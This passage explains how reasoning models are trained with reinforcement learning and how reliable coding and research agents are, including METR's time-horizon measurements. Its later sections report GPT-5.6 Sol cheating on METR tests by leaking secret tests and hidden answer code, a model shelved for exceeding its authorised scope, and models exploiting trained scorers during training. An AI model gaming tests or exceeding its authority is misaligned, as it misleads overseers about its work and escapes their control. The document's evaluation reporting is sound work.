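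A rare success has a larger effect. If one of 16 attempts is right, its advantage is about +3.9, and each wrong attempt gets −0.26. But if all 16 get the same reward, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from that question. A model with a 5% chance of being right on each attempt has at least one success in 16 attempts 56% of the time, compared with 1.6% of the time for a model with a 0.1% chance. The training questions therefore have to be ones the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

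Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with about 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Guo and colleagues avoided trained scorers for reasoning tasks because they had found that a model learns to exploit a scorer's weaknesses during long training. The checker's quality therefore matters during training as well as when a program chooses among answers.

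Training on the model's own attempts also matters. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model to correct a fixed collection of wrong solutions. The model got better at correcting mistakes like those in the collection but worse at correcting its own. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new attempts as it changes, so it trains on mistakes it currently makes.

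### What o1 and R1 gained

Both companies tested their models on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students.

| Model | One attempt | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | |
| o1 | 74% | 83% (64 attempts) |
| R1-Zero before training | 15.6% | |
| R1-Zero after training | 77.9% | 86.7% (16 attempts) |
| R1 | 79.8% | |

The R1-Zero scores are better evidence of the training's effect because they come from the same model before and after training, whereas GPT-4o and o1 may differ in other ways that OpenAI didn't disclose. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more computation spent on each answer, although each further gain took several times as much computation as the last.

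R1-Zero's chains of thought grew longer during training, reaching hundreds to thousands of tokens. They contained more checking and more alternative approaches, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. In an example from the paper, the model is solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares both sides twice, gets an equation with x⁴ in it, writes "Wait, wait" and returns to the original equation. The model has learned to go back, but it starts by squaring both sides again instead of trying a new idea.

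These habits had some basis in the model's earlier training. Guo and colleagues note that the base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. They think this training let the model produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then select from.

R1-Zero was also awkward to use, since it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. To make R1, the researchers added thousands of readable examples, more reinforcement learning, and training on tasks such as writing. The score on a code-editing test rose from 12.2% for R1-Zero to 53.3% for R1, but the score on a Chinese mathematics competition fell from 88.1% to 78.8%.

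Worked examples in the prompt consistently made R1 perform worse. With the models of 2022 and 2023, methods often worked because of such examples, as ReAct did, and AutoGPT in the simulated shop. R1 had already learned how to approach a problem, and DeepSeek advised users to just describe the problem and the format they wanted.

Even after models had learned to search within a chain of thought, a program that searched across many chains found solutions that single attempts missed. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allows 50 submissions per problem. The model wrote many programs, and a selection method chose which to submit, partly by running them on tests. The model scored 213 points, while choosing submissions at random would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough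 for a gold medal.

### The habits a model starts with

The same training can work well on one model and poorly on another. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, identical training on Countdown, the game used earlier for *Stream of Search*. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

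The researchers looked for four habits in the models' text: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did, and its checking and backtracking increased as its score rose. Llama showed little of either throughout.

This could have been a coincidence, so Gandhi and colleagues taught Llama the habits before reinforcement learning. They trained it on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen habits. Llama then improved at least as much as Qwen had. When the examples contained empty reasoning or meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30 to 35%, so longer text alone was not enough.

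Llama did equally well after examples whose answers were all wrong, as long as they showed the right habits. This is probably because the later training supplies its own test of correctness. A model that checks and backtracks sometimes reaches the right answer and earns a reward, while a model that never backtracks has no such attempts to learn from. Reinforcement learning then kept the habits that helped. After training on examples of all four habits, backtracking and checking became more common and the other two less so.

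These models had three billion parameters and played one game, Countdown, in which backtracking is obviously useful. But Gandhi and colleagues also got Llama to match Qwen by first training it on ordinary mathematical web pages selected for the same habits, instead of on Countdown examples. This makes it more likely that the text a model is trained on early affects how much it can later gain from reinforcement learning.

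### Training on whole runs

R1 couldn't use a search engine or a calculator. Guo and colleagues expected the next version to be able to, since it isn't hard to build an environment where a model can practise using tools.

The method stays much the same. Each attempt is now a run of thoughts, actions and observations, like those in ReAct, instead of a single chain of thought. A program scores the final state, for example by running a project's tests or checking whether the right ticket is in the basket. Training then makes the thoughts and actions in the successful runs more likely. It leaves out the observations, because the model didn't write them.

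For the wedding trip, developers would need a copy of the booking sites that they could reset, so that 16 attempts don't buy 16 tickets. Success is also rarer on longer tasks. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a 20-step task in 12% of runs, and a group of 16 runs contains at least one success about 87% of the time. With 100 steps, only about one group in 2,400 contains a success, so the model would learn almost nothing. Developers can start with shorter tasks or give credit for partial success, though partial credit gives the model another score to exploit.

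Slow tests also limit reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues used little of it on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate, and DeepSeek's R1 improved little over the company's earlier model on those tasks.

This kind of training addresses several weaknesses of the 2023 agents. AutoGPT prompted the model to criticise itself, but the model had not been trained to recognise which criticisms were worth acting on. In training, a run gets no reward if it repeats the same failed search until it reaches the limit, or if it falsely declares the task finished and the program checks the result.

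Habryka was therefore right that end-to-end training would make a large difference, rather than the marginal one Christiano guessed. But Christiano was right that written reasoning would become more valuable and that models trained this way would still write steps people can mostly read. R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, which shows that training for correct answers doesn't by itself keep the text readable. DeepSeek restored readability by adding a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance.

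### Whether a reasoning model is searching

Xiang and colleagues studied how closely the text written by reasoning models resembles a search by examining solutions to one mathematics problem from o1, an early version of DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

The o1 text returned to the same points several times, repeated steps, and sometimes jumped to a line that didn't follow from the one before. The researchers found the same features in text they made by running a tree search and writing out its branches in order. The model may jump because it is moving to another branch, and repeat itself because two branches contain nearly the same idea. R1 moved more smoothly and spent more of its text checking itself. Gemini usually worked through a whole solution before starting again from the beginning, even after finding the right answer.

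Xiang and colleagues suggest that OpenAI included examples of searches in o1's training data, because a model's output tends to resemble what it has learned from. They do not claim that o1 runs a tree search when it answers. OpenAI may have added such examples, but R1-Zero later developed similar behaviour without any being added. The paper also looks at only one problem per model and only at successful solutions, which is too little to show how these models usually work.

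It still seems fair to call this search by the definition used so far, but it is a loose kind, because no program tracks what the model has already tried.

In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) argue that current models wander instead of exploring systematically. They describe chains of thought that repeat work, take invalid steps and skip options. Wandering may be good enough for small problems, but the risk of missing the right option grows with each choice the model has to make.

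Models can also abandon a good idea too soon. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this "underthinking" in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They divided the chains of thought of o1-like models into individual approaches and found that more than 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one promising approach that the model had dropped. In those cases, the model had generated a good approach but judged it badly. Making the model less likely to write words that signal a change of approach, such as "alternatively", improved its accuracy without any further training. Scoring final answers gives little guidance about this problem because it doesn't show which approach the model should have continued.

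### Whether training adds abilities

Since reinforcement learning selects among attempts that the model already makes, it may only make existing abilities more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models' coverage (the share of problems that at least one attempt solves) before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then solved more problems when given many attempts, often hundreds.

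A made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen.

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | 96% |
| Trained model | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Training has made the model much more useful to someone who asks once, but on problem B it has also removed the unusual approach that occasionally worked. Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning in the trained models was already present in the base models. They found that *distillation*, which trains a model on a stronger model's chains of thought, could add new reasoning.

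One objection is that coverage counts lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues had read the chains of thought for some of the hardest problems. They found valid reasoning for most of these problems, and saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing is much harder. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had another model check the reasoning, and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, the trained model kept its lead on AIME problems even with many attempts. This result depends on how well the other model judges reasoning.

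A second reply is that the training was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it made. The gains were largest on tasks where the original model had been weakest. But the original model had already learned from R1's chains of thought, so the experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning would add to an ordinary base model.

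The two sides partly disagree about what counts as new. Suppose a base model checks its work at a given point 10% of the time, and a problem requires five such checks. The base model makes all five in one of every 100,000 attempts. If training raises the rate to 90%, the model makes all five in 59% of attempts. The base model could already do each check, but in practice nobody would have seen it solve the problem. The results of Gandhi and colleagues are consistent with this, since reinforcement learning strengthened habits that Llama had learned from examples but hardly produced those habits when Llama lacked them.

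Most users mainly need reliability, because they have no way to pick out one correct answer among 256. Yue and colleagues' result matters more for problems near the limit of what a model can do, especially if a program can check the answers. On those problems, training that makes a model's attempts more alike can make it miss solutions.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, researchers at Apple questioned whether reasoning models could handle complex problems. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), is the source of the Tower of Hanoi test described earlier. The paper compared reasoning models with similar models that didn't reason at length, using four puzzles that could be made steadily larger. The ordinary models did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both failed completely on large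 ones.

Two other findings are harder to explain. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought, but near the size at which they began to fail, they wrote shorter ones, even though they had plenty of room to write more. And giving a model the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed the model Claude Opus as a co-author. One objection was that the larger Hanoi puzzles require more text than a model can write. At an assumed ten tokens per move, 13 disks take about 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit. The objection is fair for the largest puzzles, but the moves for eight disks take only about 2,600 tokens, and the models were already failing at around that size.

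Another objection concerned a puzzle about pairs of people crossing a river, in which nobody may be with someone else's partner unless their own partner is also there. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet Apple's test counted the models' answers as failures. This was a mistake, but it doesn't explain all the failures, because the models also had trouble with three pairs, which can cross in 11 trips.

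Lawsen also asked models to write a program that prints the Hanoi moves instead of listing the moves, and they did well with 15 disks. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so this shows that the models knew the method, not that they could carry out thousands of moves without a mistake. If the goal is to solve the puzzle, writing the program is still the sensible choice, and a model with access to a computer can run it.

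*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated parts of the experiment. Models still failed at the Tower of Hanoi with about eight disks, even when allowed to solve it in stages. But they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when given only solvable versions. Size alone is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. With a boat that holds four, for example, one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, so the model only has to repeat a simple pattern.

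Apple's results fit Sinha and colleagues' view that the models had a plan but failed to carry it out. Reasoning clearly helped on the medium puzzles, so the results don't show that it was an illusion. GPT-5's score on the running-total task and GPT-5.2's accuracy on longer inputs show that the limits have also moved since then.

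## How reliable today's agents are as general problem solvers

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that run reasoning models in a loop much like ReAct's. A programmer describes a job, and the agent reads and changes the project's files until the model decides that the job is done. Suppose a travel website shows flights from Lisbon arriving in Vienna an hour too early, because its code ignores time zones. A run might go like this:

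1. The model searches the project for the code that calculates arrival times and reads those files.
2. It edits the code and adds a test for a flight that crosses a time zone.
3. The scaffold runs the tests and adds the output to the model's input. The new test passes, but an old one for overnight flights now fails.
4. The model reads the error message, changes the code again and reruns the tests.
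5. If the text is about to outgrow the context window, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary, which developers call *compaction*.
6. Once all the tests pass, the model reports what it changed and stops.

METR (2026) describes Codex and Claude Code in a comparison of scaffolds. Codex runs a simple loop, taking one action after another, and has a sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code's main loop is just as simple, but the model can start *sub-agents*, separate runs that search the code or plan the next steps. Both products have much longer prompts than METR's own scaffolds, and these include instructions such as keeping a to-do list on long tasks.

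| | AgentGPT | Claude Code and Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The program keeps a task list and hands out one task at a time | The model keeps a to-do list and can change it at any step |
| Tools | Web search, writing code, making images | Reading and editing files, running commands and tests |
| Feedback | Mostly web pages and the model's own text | Error messages and test results |
| Older results | Go into later prompts | Stay in the text until a summary replaces them |
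| Helpers | None | Sub-agents, in Claude Code |
| Going back | No stored states | Old versions of files, if the project keeps them |
| Model | GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4 | A reasoning model |

Few of these parts are new. AutoGPT already had helper agents and could run Python programs. The bigger differences are that the agent can run the project's tests and that reinforcement learning has made models better at acting on the results.

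### How much the scaffold adds

METR usually runs models in one of two scaffolds, a plain ReAct loop or Triframe. Triframe does a small search before every action. One sub-agent suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and a third group rates the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated action.

METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. To see whether the differences could be due to chance, it recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so neither difference is statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result. In preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better with Triframe but Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct, so Triframe's search isn't a clear improvement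 on ReAct's plain loop.

In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan and noticed only at the last step that its solution was poor. It submitted the solution anyway instead of going back. METR suggests that the model may avoid unticking items on a list. If so, a to-do list would help an agent keep track of its plan but make it less likely to backtrack.

The blog post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement people noticed in late 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's measurements miss it. A reply to the post points out that METR had tested both products. Both can be right if the products mostly help people who check on the agent as it works, because the agents in METR's tests work alone.

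GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, did modestly better on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, when it passed work to sub-agents. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that it scored 88.8 as a single model and 91.9 with sub-agents, a little over a quarter fewer failures.

The scaffold mattered much more on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September 2026 for the same model in two harnesses.

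| Harness | What the model keeps as it plays | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to write | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, with compaction when the conversation gets long | 99.9% | $19,000 |

Suppose the model has worked out that blue tiles open doors. If the harness drops that reasoning and the rule isn't in the model's notes, the model has to discover it again. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, so the gain can't have come mainly from longer thinking. It probably came from the model being able to build on its earlier work. On the games Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

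OpenAI had seen the same effect two months earlier, when GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled after the harness kept the model's reasoning and compacted the text (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Strands Agents claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 using the company's own harness, while the model scored 30.16% without it. Both companies had an interest in the result, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra makes a large effect believable.

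These results are consistent with METR's. A plain ReAct loop already keeps the record of a run, so Claude Code had less to add, whereas the Standard harness leaves the model with only its notes. A good scaffold also can't discover a game's rules for the model, so GPT-4 would have had to find them itself before any harness could keep them. ARC Prize observed that Astra worked out compact sets of logical rules for unfamiliar games and needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

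### How METR measures time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*. An agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. An agent with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in minutes, or run all night and fail.

According to a post on its methods by METR (2026), the current suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, which take people between one second and more than 20 hours. Each model usually attempts each task eight times. METR then fits a curve to the results,

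p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The fit determines h and β. When t equals h, the chance is ½, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β).

The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* that, on METR's original suite, the model had an estimated 50% success rate on tasks that take a person 4 hours 49 minutes, but reached 80% only on tasks that take 27 minutes. These figures imply a logistic curve with a slope (β) of about 0.58. On that curve, the model would fail about one in 28 tasks that take a person one minute.

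The 50% horizon has grown greatly. These rounded values come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
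| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable because only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long. To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and longer ones that it can't, and the suite has few tasks left that the strongest models can't do. For Opus 4.6, the confidence interval already ran from 5 to 66 hours.

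The horizon also depends on the choice of curve. When METR counted Opus 4.6 as successful on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change could only improve its record. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% later. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon dropped to about 7 hours, almost entirely because this removed a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. The human times are also uncertain, and METR estimates that a single person's time often differs from the task's true length by a factor of two or three.

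Even so, the increase from 4 minutes to 16 hours in three years is 240-fold, or about eight doublings, and none of these errors is large enough to explain it.

Much of the increase still depends on writing out reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra without a chain of thought and put its 50% time horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, though on different tasks. The researchers had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028. Astra's result is surprisingly high, but still far short of the hours that agents reach when they can reason in text and use tools.

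### A constant chance of failure

A 50% horizon doesn't tell a user how short a task has to be before an agent can do it dependably. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple answer. Ord took the pⁿ model and replaced steps with time, assuming that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

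S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The 50% time horizon h works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a task of length h has a 25% chance of completing one twice as long. The time horizon for any success rate p is h × ln p / ln 0.5, so the 80% horizon is 0.322 times the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it.

The constant-failure-rate model fit Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's first data, fairly well. Claude had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks, from which the model predicts an 80% success rate on 19-minute tasks. METR had measured 80% at 15 minutes. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better on long tasks than the model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks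 of an hour and a half, which predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time.

Given Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 289 minutes, the predicted 80% horizon was 93 minutes, more than three times the measured 27 minutes.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution,

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k).

With k = 1 this is Ord's model, in which the risk of failure is constant. With k below 1, the risk falls as a task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and gave up the constant rate.

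The new Weibull curve only partly explains Opus 4.5's results. With k = 0.6, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes gives an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but the measured 80% horizon was 27 minutes, which would require a k of about 0.48. Yet Hamilton's estimate of k for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other agents. This puzzled Ord, who suspected noise in the data. The 99% horizon is even harder to estimate. Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts it at a twentieth of what METR's curve gives, and that the data can't show which is right.

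Hamilton's result also doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose an agent faces two equally common kinds of task, one with a half-life of ten hours and the other with a half-life of ten minutes. Its average success falls from 100% to 74% over the first ten minutes, but only from 47% to 44% between one hour and two. The risk of failure is constant within every task, but it seems to fall because nearly all the long tasks that the agent completes are of the easy kind. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations, and are even compatible with a risk that rises during a task.

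Zhao shows that repeated runs can help distinguish an agent that always solves half the tasks of a given length and never solves the rest from one that has a 50% chance on every task. Two runs on the same task both succeed 50% of the time in the first case and 25% in the second. In METR's original data, repeated runs of the five leading models gave the same result so often that, under Zhao's assumptions, a constant or falling risk of failure doesn't fit. In the newer suite, whether it fits depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also suggests that human time may be only a loose measure of how hard a task is for an AI system, which could explain the results.

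### Getting the same result twice

Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian in which the model either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of the sets of repeated runs on a task. They would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent. A user who tries an agent on such a task a few times therefore learns a good deal about whether it will succeed next time.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen can be inconsistent. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), Agent S3, running GPT-5, attempted each task ten times. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times. A user with a reliable checker and ten attempts could therefore get close to 78%, but someone who needs the agent to work every time can count on only about 36%. The paper attributes the inconsistency to randomness during a run, ambiguous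 instructions and variation in the agent's behaviour.

Two successful runs can also differ in ways that matter. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures whether an agent reaches the same outcome, takes a similar path and uses a similar amount of money and computation across repeated runs. An agent that always books the right ticket, but through a different website each time, is hard to audit.

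### Research tasks at work

METR's tasks have clear goals and can be scored automatically. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

Drawing METR's curve through the two October figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Two points are weak evidence, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also estimates OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, and Google's at nine minutes. Naam argues that extrapolations from METR's data exaggerate what agents can do in real research by a factor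 of more than 30.

Part of that gap comes from how people measure human time. METR's times are for skilled programmers new to the task, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. Work that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might then take one of METR's testers two or three hours. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon in METR's tests was about four hours, so the two measurements may be closer than they look. Naam has a stronger case that real work is messier, since METR's scores come from tasks with little ambiguity.

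METR itself has begun to test messier work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's November update. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although the best models had improved at this from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

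Kirgis and colleagues found a similar split in July 2026, when they gave research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that running experiments is no longer the hardest part of research for an agent.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, report much lower scores on a benchmark of professional work in fields such as chip design, law and finance, where the best model scored 12%. They designed the test to be hard for the strongest models, so the 12% doesn't estimate how often agents succeed at ordinary office work.

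### Passing a test without doing the task

If the agent on the travel website leaves the arrival times wrong, it has simply failed. If it changes the test so that the wrong time passes, it has gamed its score. If it corrects the times by logging into another team's server without permission, it has solved the problem but exceeded its authority. A success rate that doesn't distinguish these cases can make an agent look better or worse than it is.

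Cheating can strongly affect a measurement, as tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show. METR (2026) tested the model before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

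| How METR treated the cheating runs | Sol's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. It usually counts runs with cheating as failures, but a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR also notes that the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. It took some comfort in how obvious the cheating was, because more serious misbehaviour would probably have been visible too. If later models seemed to behave much better, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

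A developer may hold back even a very capable model if it exceeds its authorised scope. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its scope in internal tests.

### Which tasks suit an agent

Agents do best where a program can check the work. In an extreme case, according to thezvi's *AI #196*, Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a mathematical problem open since 1859. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language whose software checks every step, so Claude could try any number of rewrites without anyone having to trust its judgement. Because a person took part in the proof, it doesn't show what an agent can do alone.

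A clear score is not enough for agents to succeed when progress needs new ideas. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents could measure every attempt, as AlphaEvolve can, but volunteers competing on the same task had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and the easy improvements were gone. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each run could cost up to $10,000. METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 for each 1%.

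Agents also do better when their goals are stated, because they can't test their work against requirements that nobody has written down. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists ways in which METR's tasks are easier than real ones, most of which METR had acknowledged. Automatic scoring leaves little room for open-ended goals or value judgements, and the agent doesn't have to deal with other agents. Lee adds that people in real workplaces may not know at first what needs doing, and may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

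METR's tasks also seldom limit resources or penalize mistakes heavily, which makes it easier for an agent to recover from a bad step. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had trouble with a task that allowed only a fixed number of queries to a function. In several runs, it used up most of its queries in an automated script that didn't print the results, a bug that would have wasted only a few seconds in ordinary programming.

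OpenAI's figures for different kinds of work fit this pattern. Its agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models. Monitoring a run doesn't alter it, but a bad launch can waste expensive computation. The tasks also differ in length and difficulty, so the figures don't isolate the effect of being able to undo a mistake. On the wedding trip, a person should check the plan before the agent pays for a non-refundable ticket.
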